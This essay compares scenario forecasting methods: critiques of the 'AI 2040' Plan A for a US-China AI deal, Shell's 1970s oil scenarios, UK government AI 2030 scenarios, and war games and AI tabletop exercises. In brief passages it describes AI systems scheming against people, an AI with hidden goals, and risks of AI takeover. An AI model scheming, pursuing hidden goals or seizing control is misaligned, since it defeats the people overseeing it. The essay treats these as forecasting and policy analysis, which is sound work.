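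Writing a scenario can also mislead the writer. Someone who has described a future in detail may become more confident in it while still being confused about the parts they skipped, and may think it likelier because it is now easy to imagine (the simulation heuristic). AI Futures Project answers that abstract arguments leave even more confusion, and that outside reviewers can find what remains in a scenario. It gives no evidence that abstract arguments are worse. Reviewers help, especially if they don't share the writer's assumptions. AI Futures Project gives Plan A low odds, which suggests that its writers did not convince themselves it would happen, though they may still be overconfident about how well it would work.

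The team thinks the biggest risk may be anchoring too much on one scenario, since even a best guess about the future can be unlikely. It recommends choosing policies that would work in many plausible worlds and writing many scenarios with different starting conditions. *AI 2040* follows this advice only in part. The authors deliberately used a later default date than in *AI 2027*, to spread their scenarios across their uncertainty. They also sketched four other choices for the US:

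- **Plan B:** sabotage China's AI projects and use the extra time for safety.
- **Plan C:** have the leading company spend part of its lead on safety.
- **Plan D:** race ahead at nearly full speed.
- **Plan S:** shut down the development of more advanced AI everywhere.

These sketches are much less detailed, and they differ in the American decision. A test of whether Plan A is robust would need to keep the plan and change the world around it, so that, for example, China has already caught up by 2029 or AI progress has stalled. *AI 2040* took its authors most of a year, so they can't write many scenarios of that size, but they say that even a one-page scenario is better than nothing.

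### What passing and failing the test show

AI Futures Project calls it "a big red flag" if someone can't write a scenario in which their policies solve the hard problems. It compares a successful scenario to a builder's blueprint, which isn't enough to win a contract but is reasonable to require from every bidder. The comparison slightly overstates the value of scenarios, because blueprints are easier to check. Engineers largely agree on how to calculate whether a beam will hold, but there is no agreed way to work out whether China will admit American inspectors. As a result, people tend to find a scenario plausible if they already share its author's views.

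A failure may also be the writer's fault. Suppose that half of all policy proposals are sound, and that a skilled writer can produce a convincing story for 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones. If this writer fails, the chance that the proposal is unsound is

0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

A weaker writer might succeed with only 40% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones. If that writer fails, the chance that the proposal is unsound rises only from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. With either writer, a success raises the chance that the proposal is sound only to 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a failure is strong evidence against a proposal only if the writer would probably have succeeded with a sound one.

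Krier thinks it is not very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome. The authors reply that it is very difficult to do this coherently, because ideas they liked often turned out to conflict with other parts of the plan and they had to choose. Both could be right, because writing exposes contradictions between the parts of a story, but an assumption made at the start can be consistent with everything that follows and still be wrong.

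The largest such assumption in *AI 2040* is about the US government. Astral Codex Ten describes America as wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries follow their own incentives. Friedman objects that a stress test can't assume the political change that the policy needs. Someone advising a president does have to assume that the president will take the advice, but Plan A also needs Congress, the courts, privately owned AI companies and later presidents to cooperate for more than a decade, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. The scenario's own method requires asking what each of them would do given their incentives.

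### Would China agree, and then what?

*AI 2040* argues that China's leaders also worry about losing control of AI, and that they would welcome an enforced tie in a race they are losing. Friedman thinks Washington would be least willing to accept the terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China will think it is losing. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and lists industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, power plants and industrial robots.

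A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement thought AI 2040 used the word "China" too loosely. It gives the president, Congress and the AI companies separate interests, but the interests of China's leaders and citizens can also differ. A deal that makes the average Chinese citizen much richer could still weaken Xi Jinping and his inner circle, who would decide whether to sign it. Someone replied that losing the race to superintelligence would put these leaders in far greater danger, which may be true but would only persuade them to sign if they believed it.

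According to the critique, the story also skips over a hard problem. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress towards an AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators want to ban this and Chinese regulators don't, so the US president calls Xi: "They bargain and threaten. They yell at each other." Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the US adopts one too. The plan has no procedure for settling such disputes, although it deliberately makes each country able to destroy much of the other's computing power, by having China build new data centres in Canada and the US build them in Mongolia. An official deciding whether to sign would surely want to know what the two countries could do if talks failed, short of destroying data centres.

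One of the authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better arrangement, but that even this one would be much better than the status quo. That is a reasonable reply about whether the plan would be an improvement, but it doesn't explain why either country would sign.

Mowshowitz notes that many agreements look impossible until governments sign them, and AI 2040 never said this one was likely. Friedman says its authors give the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

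### Should critics have to write their own?

Alexander recalls Kokotajlo describing Plan A as a floor. By that standard, when politicians propose something else, people should ask where it would lead and demand better if the result would be worse than Plan A. The team has urged AI companies to write their own coherent visions. Mowshowitz thinks critics who accept that superintelligence may come soon should try to come up with better plans.

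They have a point, because choosing a policy means comparing it with the alternatives. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that the plan would give governments physical access to almost everything people do with AI. One of the AI 2040 authors asked whether surveillance would be any less bad under Plans B, C or D, and invited the critic to sketch a different plan. If the problem is just as bad under every alternative, it isn't a reason to reject Plan A. Lifland estimates a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A and 25% if the US keeps racing, though he is not at all confident in the exact figures.

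But a critic can be right about a flaw without having a better plan. Mowshowitz quotes one who doubts that voters would let China build thousands of data centres in Canada. Someone could know this from studying Canadian politics and have no idea how to make AI safe. If the authors expected a whole scenario from every critic, they would lose many of the specialists they need as reviewers.

Krier objects to having a big plan at all. He would rather have governments keep their options open and learn by trial and error. The authors reply that Plan A would give governments ten more years to do that. Krier could still describe a few years of trial and error in far fewer than 90 pages, with enough detail to show what happens when an error is serious.

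One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement wrote a counter-story only a few paragraphs long. In it, an Indian company publishes a paper about making its AI smoother to use, and India's lenient regulator approves it. Academics suspect that the AI has also become smarter and that the paper leaves out important details. The American regulator has 200 employees, who are also dealing with complaints about biased AI and a data centre that is harming fish. By the time the American regulator makes any progress with the Indians, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. A month later, tests suggest that the technique may be making AI systems more inclined to scheme against people. The warning takes another month to reach the president, who is busy with a war and a speech about the fish.

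The commenter concluded that regulators could at most halve the pace of algorithmic progress this way, and that governments would do better to control chips and the factories that make them. The commenter had also proposed dismantling the supply chain for advanced chips. One of the authors called that proposal "plausibly as good or better than Plan A, not sure".

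## Shell, and scenario planning in business and government

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040* to find the weak points in a plan its members favoured. Half a century earlier, planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell wrote scenarios to make their colleagues question plans they were already carrying out. These became the best-known scenarios in business, largely because of a story that they had prepared Shell for the 1973 oil crisis.

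### From nuclear war to oil prices

In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, began telling brief stories about how hostile countries might use nuclear weapons. Leo Rosten, one of his friends in the film business, suggested calling them "scenarios", according to *The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner's admiring strategy+business profile of Shell's chief scenario planner. Kahn later founded the Hudson Institute, which sold similar methods to companies. Fosbrook (2017) explains in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* that companies were interested because many corporate planners thought their forecasts depended too heavily on recent economic data and left out social and political change.

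In 1965 Shell introduced a forecasting system of this kind, the Unified Planning Machinery, which looked six years ahead. The same year, it put a veteran employee named Ted Newland in what he called "a little cubicle on the 18th floor" and told him to think about the future (Wilkinson and Kupers, *Living in the Futures*, 2013). In 1967 Newland and Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, joined a Hudson Institute exercise that looked ahead to 2000. Wack moved to London in 1971 and led much of Shell's scenario work for the next decade.

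Wack had already tried the method in France, with disappointing results. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how he started from two uncertainties: how much natural gas would be available, and whether France would open up an oil market that favoured French companies. Two outcomes for each gave four scenarios. Each suggested an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted and managers had no basis for choosing between them. Wack called such scenarios "first-generation" and thought many companies gave up on the method at this stage. A second article he wrote that year opens with a futurist who had shown him six scenarios. Wack found them beautifully written but "impenetrable", because managers wouldn't know what to do with them.

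### Rain that has already fallen

Wack's solution was to separate what was uncertain from what he called predetermined elements. These are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will happen, but whose consequences have yet to appear. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict that something extraordinary will happen within two days at Rishikesh, three or four days later at Allahabad, and two days after that at Benares.

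To find the equivalent for oil, his team studied each of the main exporting countries and asked what its government would want. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave some oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but the team expected its reserves to start shrinking after about five years, which gave it a reason to raise prices and perhaps pump less. Wack concluded that no country had both ample reserves and ample use for the income.

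Meanwhile, demand was growing fast. American oil production had peaked, gas production there was levelling off, and Japan's oil consumption was rising by about 20% a year. Importers would need far more oil from the Middle East, and the governments there had good reasons not to supply it. The team concluded that a disruption was coming whatever else happened, but did not know when it would come, how high prices would go, or how governments and companies would react.

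Most of this came from research into reserves and national budgets, and the team wrote its later scenarios largely to present the conclusions. But Wack also gave some credit to the failed first-generation scenarios. Working through them had shown the planners how the uncertainties were connected and that some outcomes were impossible, and he thought they could not have written the later scenarios without doing so. This is a rare claim from Shell that scenarios taught the people who wrote them, though Wack made it more than ten years afterwards.

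### Three miracles

In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios to Shell's top managers. In three of them, a disruption arrived around 1975, when the oil producers were due to renegotiate prices. In the other three, there was somehow enough oil. The team wrote those mainly to show managers how much they would have to believe to carry on as before.

One of these needed what the team called three miracles. Explorers would have to find enough oil everywhere they looked. The producing countries would have to sell as much as their customers wanted, even if they had no use for the money. And there could be no wars, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of providing the reserves needed. If only three provinces had to succeed, and their chances were independent, the probability would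 be 0.3³, or about 3%.

This is the conjunction rule, which critics usually apply to detailed forecasts such as *AI 2027*, but Wack's team applied it to the business-as-usual future. It had seemed safe to managers because nobody had written down everything it required. The argument also used a probability, although Shell's planners became famous for planning without probabilities.

The managers liked the presentation, but over the next few months Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on it. He came to believe that managers make decisions using a mental model of the world built up from experience, and that a scenario which leaves this model unchanged is "like water on a stone". He had been trying to write scenarios that would not embarrass him when he later compared them with reality, but now he tried to change managers' assumptions.

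He therefore treated the disruption as the normal case in the 1973 scenarios. He kept two optimistic "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or 15 years late, so that managers could work out how much they would regret preparing too early. He warned the oil drillers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told refiners and shippers that their industry would soon be growing slowly.

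Shell's planners often denied that they were predicting anything. One member of the team recalled answering "We're not forecasters" when prices rose and people congratulated them on being right. But Wack also wrote of the 1973 disruption that "we knew it would happen", a bold prediction that left open only the date, the price and people's reactions.

### Was Shell ready?

War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, and Arab producers imposed an oil embargo. In an anniversary booklet, Shell (2013) wrote that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst" because they had already imagined it. Kleiner writes that the planners warned that oil could go from $2 a barrel to as much as $10, and that their scenarios helped Shell grow from one of the weaker big oil companies into one of the two strongest.

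The scenario documents are less impressive. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, quotes them at length in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). He reports that a study from January 1971 considered no price above $2.75 for 1975, and that in January 1973 the highest price in any of the team's scenarios was $6.15. Kleiner gives the actual price in 1975 as $13. The planners were right about the direction, but the price rose to more than twice their highest figure. The crisis also came roughly two years earlier than they expected.

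The team's most famous image may date from after the crisis. In his article, Wack compares Shell in 1973 to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend, and calls the coming turbulence "the rapids". Jefferson traces the term to a report from October 1974, a year after the embargo, and credits it to a colleague, Gareth Price. But Andersson (2021) writes in *Ghost in a Shell* that the team started work on the Rapids scenarios in 1971. Jefferson is not neutral, since he often disagreed with Wack and Newland, and there is only his word that he privately told Shell's chairman oil would reach $10 to $12. His claim about the term, however, rests on a dated report, which is better evidence than anyone's memory of having been right.

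Shell was not the only oil company that expected trouble. Andersson reports that its competitor BP predicted in a 1967 study that OPEC, the exporters' cartel, would restrict supply. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, adds that other companies were warning governments about shortages. Kleiner himself writes that Wack and Newland believed everybody in the industry knew the old system was ending but nobody was prepared to act. If so, Shell's advantage must have come from how it used that knowledge.

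Wilkinson and Kupers looked for evidence that Shell anticipated events better than other companies and found "no solid examples". Both had worked at Shell, Wilkinson for nearly a decade on the scenario team, and they interviewed top executives and almost every surviving veteran of the scenario operation. Their failure to find a good example is strong evidence against the legend of Shell's foresight, because they admire the method and had good reason to include one.

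Historians also disagree about whether the scenarios influenced Shell's operations. According to Turnbull, Fosbrook doubts that they did, but Turnbull finds evidence in Wack's papers that they did. Jefferson gives a clear example in which work on scenarios changed a major decision, though probably for the worse. Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning at the time, recalled that early work by Newland and his colleagues led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. Shell bought half of a nuclear reactor company in 1973 and sold its share in 1981, after concluding that it could not build the reactor profitably.

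Other decisions turned out better. Jefferson thinks the team was most useful when it discouraged overoptimistic investment. In the mid-1970s Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion because demand seemed to be recovering. Jefferson used the team's scenarios to help persuade its planners that customers were only rebuilding their stocks. In 1981 he argued successfully against expanding Shell's refineries in Europe, using a scenario called "Hard Times" in which oil prices rose sharply and then fell. Both decisions are specific and plausibly linked to a scenario, but the evidence comes from Jefferson, who had argued for them.

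In March 1976, Jefferson had a hunch that the Shah of Iran's opponents would overthrow him, but only one colleague on Shell's planning team took it seriously. The revolution came in 1979 and oil prices soared again. Jefferson says that Wack and Newland missed the danger and then prepared too late for the collapse in prices that followed. Kleiner credits Shell's planners with warning of both events. The team had produced so many scenarios by then that people looking back could find one that fitted almost any event, and also find senior planners who hadn't believed it, which helps explain the disagreement.

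Shell's later success is weak evidence that its scenarios helped, because oil companies in general made very large profits after the embargo, and Shell differed from its competitors in many ways besides having a scenario team.

Shell also had political reasons for spreading its scenarios. Andersson argues that they were tools of influence for a company that feared regulation. Turnbull writes that in October 1973 Wack and his colleagues visited the governments of oil-importing countries to argue for saving energy. Shell hoped that lower demand for oil would weaken the threat of nationalisation. Turnbull also describes a retreat at a French monastery, where Wack and Newland deliberately frustrated senior executives for four or five days, hoping to make them more receptive. Newland later said of scenarios, "You are trying to manipulate people into being open-minded." Recht's complaint that people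 use scenarios to advance their own goals applies to Shell at least as much as to *AI 2027*.

### Wider ranges, changed minds and better forecasts

We can't observe how Shell would have handled 1973 without its scenarios, but researchers can run experiments that give scenarios to some people and not to others. Such experiments are surprisingly rare. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using scenario planning. Yet in 2015, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues wrote in *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* that evidence about its effect on managers' thinking was "almost nonexistent". They found only three earlier experiments, all with students.

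Two of these measured confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker tested how scenarios affect confidence ranges, such as a manager being 90% sure that next year's oil price will be between $60 and $80. People usually make such ranges too narrow. Scenarios made the students in his experiments less confident, so they widened their ranges. He thought a detailed story makes an unfamiliar future seem more likely than it is, and that this bias helps to correct another, people's excessive confidence in the future they already expect.

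Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found the reverse. They had 186 people read no scenarios, one or two about how a quantity might change, then forecast it over the next fifty years. Reading one or two scenarios made people more confident. The two results do not quite contradict each other, because Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished how confident people said they were from how uncertain they were about the quantity itself, and someone can feel surer of a forecast while still giving a wide range.

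Phadnis and colleagues ran three experiments with working experts, who judged long-range investments in their own field. An expert's opinion of an investment changed according to how well it did in the scenario, but using several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. For example, an expert who has just considered a future in which trade moves from one coast to another will presumably think less of expanding a port on the first.

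This result is the most relevant of the three to scenario forecasts, because the participants were experts making the kind of judgements they make at work. It suggests that whoever chooses the scenario also influences the conclusion. If writing scenarios has a similar effect, someone who spends a year on a story about very fast AI progress may come to favour policies that suit fast progress, even if their estimate of its likelihood hasn't changed. Writing a second scenario about slow progress would be a sensible precaution.

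Each of these effects can occur without greater accuracy. Suppose a manager gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, and only five contain the true value. After a scenario exercise, the manager doubles the width of every range, and eight contain it. The manager is now better calibrated, but the best guess in the middle of each range may be no more accurate. If nine of the original ranges had already contained the true value, doubling them would only have made them vaguer. Similarly, a scenario that changes a manager's mind about an investment improves the decision only if that scenario is likely enough to matter.

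To test accuracy, researchers need forecasts that come due soon enough to be scored, which rules out most fifty-year forecasts. Tetlock ran such tests with scenario exercises and political forecasts. Businesses have mostly relied on weaker evidence. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies by Rohrbeck and Schwarz, who concluded that formal work on the future helps companies notice change, interpret it and respond. But well-run companies may be both better at these things and more likely to pay for such work.

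### Five futures for British officials

Governments now use scenario planning for AI. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote five scenarios for 2030 to help officials test policies. It wrote them quickly so they would be ready for an international summit on AI safety that November. The published version is *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025).

Its method began with "critical uncertainties", which are factors that matter a great deal and could plausibly turn out very differently. GO-Science chose five: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate. It then described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 2⁵, or 32, combinations. Analysts compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative,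 and GO-Science wrote these up as stories. It scored each from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Use | Access | Safety | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

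An official working on rules for freely available AI models could ask how those rules would work in "Unpredictable Advanced AI", where anyone can use a powerful system, and then in "AI Disrupts the Workforce", where technology companies control the systems. The scenarios contain no new British policies, so the official can add one and consider what would change.

International cooperation scores no higher than 3 in any of the five scenarios, and it reaches 3 only in the one where AI disappoints. An official therefore can't use the set to see how a policy would work if AI became very powerful and countries cooperated closely. GO-Science deliberately avoided mostly pleasant futures because it thought policymakers needed problems to solve. But a policy can also fail because the world turns out better than expected, for example by restricting something that has become safe.

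GO-Science published a new set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026 because AI and world politics had changed so much. It cites METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI could complete about half the time had grown from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users had grown from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million by late 2025. China had become the leader in models that anyone can download, and the US government had shifted its priority from safety to growth.

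The office kept most of its original framework but made job losses a sixth uncertainty. Reviewers had pointed out that the 2023 version mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. A company can give every employee an AI assistant without dismissing anyone. GO-Science also moved shortages of inputs such as computing power under capability, since they directly limit how good AI can get. Then it rewrote all the stories:

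| 2026 scenario | AI progress | What happens by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | AI causes less disruption than expected |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Downloadable models nearly match the best ones, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | People stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI replaces many office workers, and most profits go abroad |
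| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and has hidden goals |

GO-Science added "Augmented Growth" to balance risks with opportunities. It partly fills the gap in the 2023 set because it combines capable AI with shared international safety standards.

The bottom of the capability scale also rose. In "AI Disappoints", a scenario from the 2023 set, AI in 2030 was only somewhat better than in the early 2020s. In the new set, even the lowest score means AI substantially more capable than the systems of 2026. Officials who had used "AI Disappoints" as their cautious case would have been preparing for a future that was no longer possible.

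Wack would probably have seen this method as similar to his French experiment. GO-Science uses more uncertainties and far better research, but it still starts by combining the uncertainties, and officials still have to work out which of five conflicting futures to prepare for. Wack's "predetermined elements" appear mainly in a list of key findings. For instance, GO-Science expects that in every scenario AI will keep improving and the United States and China will keep competing. An official with little time might learn more from that list than from the five scenarios.

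### Scenarios without probabilities

GO-Science does not estimate how likely each scenario is. It argues that under deep uncertainty nobody knows even the full range of possibilities, so collecting data or calculating probabilities won't resolve the uncertainty. Climate scientists have long argued about whether to assign probabilities to their own scenarios.

Shell's planners had more practical reasons. Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they were usually right. Tomorrow tends to resemble today, so people come to trust forecasts, which then fail when a company most needs them. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

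Probabilities can also end a discussion too early, because a manager who hears that a scenario has a 5% chance may stop listening. When Shell's planners wrote three scenarios, managers tended to treat the middle one as the best guess, so from 1989 they usually wrote two. Wilkinson and Kupers point out that nobody has to be for or against a story, which lets executives discuss an unwelcome future without contradicting the boss.

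These are good reasons to leave probabilities out of a workshop, but someone eventually has to make a decision. Suppose a government programme costs £100 million and would save £1 billion in Take-Off but nothing in the other four scenarios. It is worth the money only if Take-Off has more than a 10% chance. An official who funds the programme on financial grounds is implicitly assuming that it does. The official only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 10%, and colleagues can challenge that judgement once it is written down.

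GO-Science also implies some likelihoods that it declines to state. One of its key findings is that a few companies are expected to keep dominating the most advanced AI. This makes the Open Frontier scenario, where many companies and countries compete at the frontier, sound unlikely, but a reader can't tell whether GO-Science means a 30% chance or a 3% chance.

A more serious objection is that events can never prove such scenarios wrong. GO-Science writes that the real future will include elements from each scenario and may move from one to another. Almost anything that happens by 2030 will fit that description, so the planners will learn little from comparing the scenarios with events.

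The objection is a little too strong, because a set of scenarios does fail if reality falls outside all of them. Shell's January 1973 set failed this way on the price of oil. But it could fail only because the planners had specified a maximum price, and most of the GO-Science scenarios have no such limits. In Slow Burn, for example, AI in 2030 remains "limited at producing novel insights". By October, four months after publication, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, according to Todd. A critic could say that Slow Burn was already out of date, but a defender could reply that its AI outperforms experts in fields where answers are easy to check, as mathematical proofs are.

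GO-Science could settle disputes like this and still keep its stories. For each scenario, it could list a few measurements for 2028, such as the share of British companies that let AI act without human approval, and the range it would expect for each. It could then separately ask experts for probabilities on those measurements, and publish the probabilities after officials had held their workshops.

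## War games and tabletop exercises

Shell's planners had to work out for themselves what the governments of Saudi Arabia and Iran would want. In a war game, other people play those governments and pursue their goals. A tabletop exercise is similar but usually has fewer rules and more discussion. Both produce a series of dated events, much like a written scenario, but no single author controls what happens.

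### How players produce a story

The organisers write an opening that leads up to a hard decision, and give each team a role and some aims. The teams discuss their moves separately. An umpire, or a group of umpires called the control team, rules on what the moves achieve and tells each team what it would know. The teams then move again, and after several rounds they have produced a sequence of events that none of them planned.

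American foreign policymakers have played games like this since the 1950s at RAND, MIT, the Pentagon and the CIA, according to *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises* (Mandel, 2011). A participant in the games of the early 1960s told the broadcaster WGBH that they usually began with something like an uprising in East Germany. In the game, Soviet forces would then take over Berlin, and the American team had to decide what to do about the Western garrisons there. The control team fed both sides false information to provoke them.

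Some games now include companies too. MIT Wargaming Lab's *Flagship Games* describes a 2025 game in which 30 people formed four teams, playing the US government, European governments, the Russian government, and companies from the US and Europe.

Events in a game run forwards from the first move, but the organisers still control how the story begins. According to a summary on the blog A Horse of Peas (2007), H. A. DeWeerd, who designed scenarios at RAND, observed in 1974 that designers often start with the crisis they want and work backwards to explain it. Kokotajlo tried to avoid this habit by writing his 2021 forecast one year at a time.

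### Schelling's impossible list

The economist Thomas Schelling, who took part in many crisis games, gave the best-known argument for them in a 1987 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes at length. Schelling wrote that people, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot draw up "a list of the things that would never occur to" them. Anything they list has already occurred to them. Thinking harder helps an analyst examine the listed possibilities but doesn't reveal the missing ones.

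An opponent in a war game thinks of different moves and has a reason to look for ones the other side has overlooked. Someone writing a scenario about an American blockade has to invent the Soviet response, and will probably invent one that the American plan can handle.

An opponent in a game has much more reason than a colleague asked for comments to spend hours looking for the most damaging move. Schelling went further and thought games could produce insights that no amount of analysis, reflection or discussion could. That claim is too strong, because a colleague can also point out a missing possibility in conversation. Games are also limited to ideas that occur to someone taking part.

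Some of the early games surprised the people who ran them. One participant told WGBH he had expected that it would be easy to create a crisis that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. The first game he joined concentrated on the headquarters of America's nuclear bombers because its organisers thought the important events would happen there, but over many games almost nothing did.

Another game tested a plan in which the United States, Britain, France and West Germany had agreed what to do in each of three stages of a crisis, so that they wouldn't have to argue about it at the time. After two and a half days of play, everyone agreed that they were still having the same arguments, but now about which stage they were in. Someone writing a scenario could easily have missed this problem, because the writer decides when each stage begins.

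*A focus on gaming for research*, a brochure promoting RAND's games, credits a 1961 RAND game with the idea for the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Other people had the idea without a game, including Jess Gorkin, the editor of Parade magazine, who publicly called for a hotline in 1960. The game may still have helped by making officials feel the need for a hotline.

### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

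In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) describe a game in which China invades Taiwan in 2026. They designed it for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and ran it 24 times, usually for about six turns, which covered three weeks of fighting.

Many military games rely on the umpires' judgement, but this one used written rules based on past wars and weapons tests. For every 25 supersonic missiles fired at a group of ships, someone rolled a 20-sided die. A roll of 1–6 meant no hits, 7–13 meant one, 14–17 two and 18–19 three, while a 20 destroyed the whole group. In the designers' example, Chinese bombers fire 96 missiles at three American ships, which takes four rolls. The rolls are 13, 3, 15 and 2, so there are 1 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 3 hits, which put all three ships out of action.

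The designers identified 25 uncertain assumptions, such as whether Japan would let American aircraft fight from bases there. Even with only two options for each, there are about 33.5 million combinations. They ran the most likely combination three times, then changed the assumptions that seemed both uncertain and important. Most runs used assumptions that favoured China, though the report gives the number as 19 in one place and 18 in another.

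| Assumptions | Result | Chinese troops ashore at the end (average) | Length (average) | US aircraft lost (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Two Chinese defeats, and a stalemate going against China | 30,000 | 14 days | 270 |
| Favour China | Mostly stalemates, no clear Chinese victory | 43,000 | 21 days | 484 |
| Favour Taiwan | Quick Chinese defeats | 22,000 | 7 days | 200 |
| Taiwan fights alone | Chinese victory | 165,000 | 70 days | n/a |

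China also won in a scenario that the designers built to find out what it would need to defeat the United States. In that scenario, Japan stayed neutral and China could stop American bombers.

Several events recurred whatever the assumptions. China always got troops onto Taiwan, then struggled to supply them. In 21 of the 24 runs it landed in the south, where the defences were weaker. In the most likely scenario, about 90% of the aircraft that the United States and its allies lost were on the ground. This suggests that more shelters at air bases would help in many versions of the war.

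The designers also learned from the players. After a few runs they realised that the outcome depended heavily on whether one type of American missile could hit moving ships. They checked published sources, found no clear answer, and began to vary the assumption. Players with experience in the Pacific told them that the US Navy always keeps submarines in the Philippine Sea, so they added some. New players also tried strategies that the designers hadn't considered. Most were bad, but a few were better than anything the designers had found.

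In one run of a war game about Taiwan, the Chinese player tried to defend China's coast while invading the island and lost the whole invasion fleet in a single turn. Someone who had played only that run would have concluded that Taiwan was easy to defend. *AI 2027* resembles a single run with a second ending added.

Cancian and colleagues do not treat the losses in their games as predictions, since two teams with the same forces may use them differently. They also distinguish what they learned by playing from what they had put into the rules. For example, they calculated, without needing to play a game, that China probably has enough ballistic missiles to cover the parking areas at every military airfield in Japan. The games also do not show how likely an invasion is. The players acted as military commanders, so no team could decide to negotiate or use nuclear weapons.

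The rules may be wrong. Under them, about 7% of supersonic missiles would hit a defended ship, whereas in real attacks on ships that were alert and fought back, 34 of 124 anti-ship missiles hit, or 27%. The designers thought 7% might be too low and tried 25% in some runs. The higher rate helped Taiwan, because China had far more ships exposed. A novelist or a forecaster could make the same mistake, but would be much less likely to write down the number for others to check.

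CSIS later studied a Chinese blockade of Taiwan in 26 games, each covering up to 20 weeks. In most games the organisers fixed how far each side would escalate, but in five the players chose. CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) reports that some of these five became very violent, while in others the teams found a way to stop. The organisers found pressure to escalate at every level of violence. An author writing a single story about a blockade has to choose between escalation and compromise, and could easily make either seem inevitable.

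### Lie detectors and AI races

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise lasts four hours and has 8–14 players. At the start, an American company has just built an AI that programs better than the best humans, and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence. According to the project, cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a third world war. The AI does what people want in some games but not in others.

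Kokotajlo's favourite example of a surprise came from one of the games his team ran while drafting *AI 2027*. Some players proposed using their very capable AI systems to design a working lie detector. The organisers thought this was probably possible and allowed it.

He told jasmi.news that it "changed everything". The American and Chinese presidents were negotiating a treaty, and each side's advisers wanted to know how they could trust the other side. Now both countries' leaders would sit in front of the machine every day and say whether they knew of anyone breaking the treaty or trying to. A country could cheat only by keeping its own leaders from finding out.

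The president then used the machine at home to test people's loyalty. Many turned out to have been pretending to be loyal, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says that before the game, his team hadn't been thinking at all about this invention, which had made a treaty possible and nearly destroyed a government.

This is a good example of Schelling's point, because Kokotajlo's team worked full-time on the future of AI and still needed someone else to raise the idea. The loyalty tests are more telling, because a reviewer might well have suggested lie detectors for checking treaties, but someone playing a nervous president has a reason to use them on the cabinet.

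Having many players also helps. If only one person in 100 would think of lie detectors, the chance that at least one of ten players does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Over 25 games with different players each time, it rises to 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. The real figure would be lower if the players had similar backgrounds and ideas. The same calculation applies to 250 people answering an email, so part of the benefit comes from asking many people and could be had with less effort.

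The episode is much weaker evidence about what will happen, because everything after the invention depended on the organisers' ruling that it would work. If they had ruled that it was right only 80% of the time, or that China would refuse to trust a machine designed by American AI, the treaty might have collapsed. Replaying the game with each of those rulings would be a sensible next step.

Intelligence Rising is an older exercise about competition over AI, in which teams play governments such as the United States and China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators have published lessons from 43 games over four years. They found that AI races made the world less stable, that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and that cybersecurity mattered a lot. They also found that unexpected crises could change the course of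 AI development.

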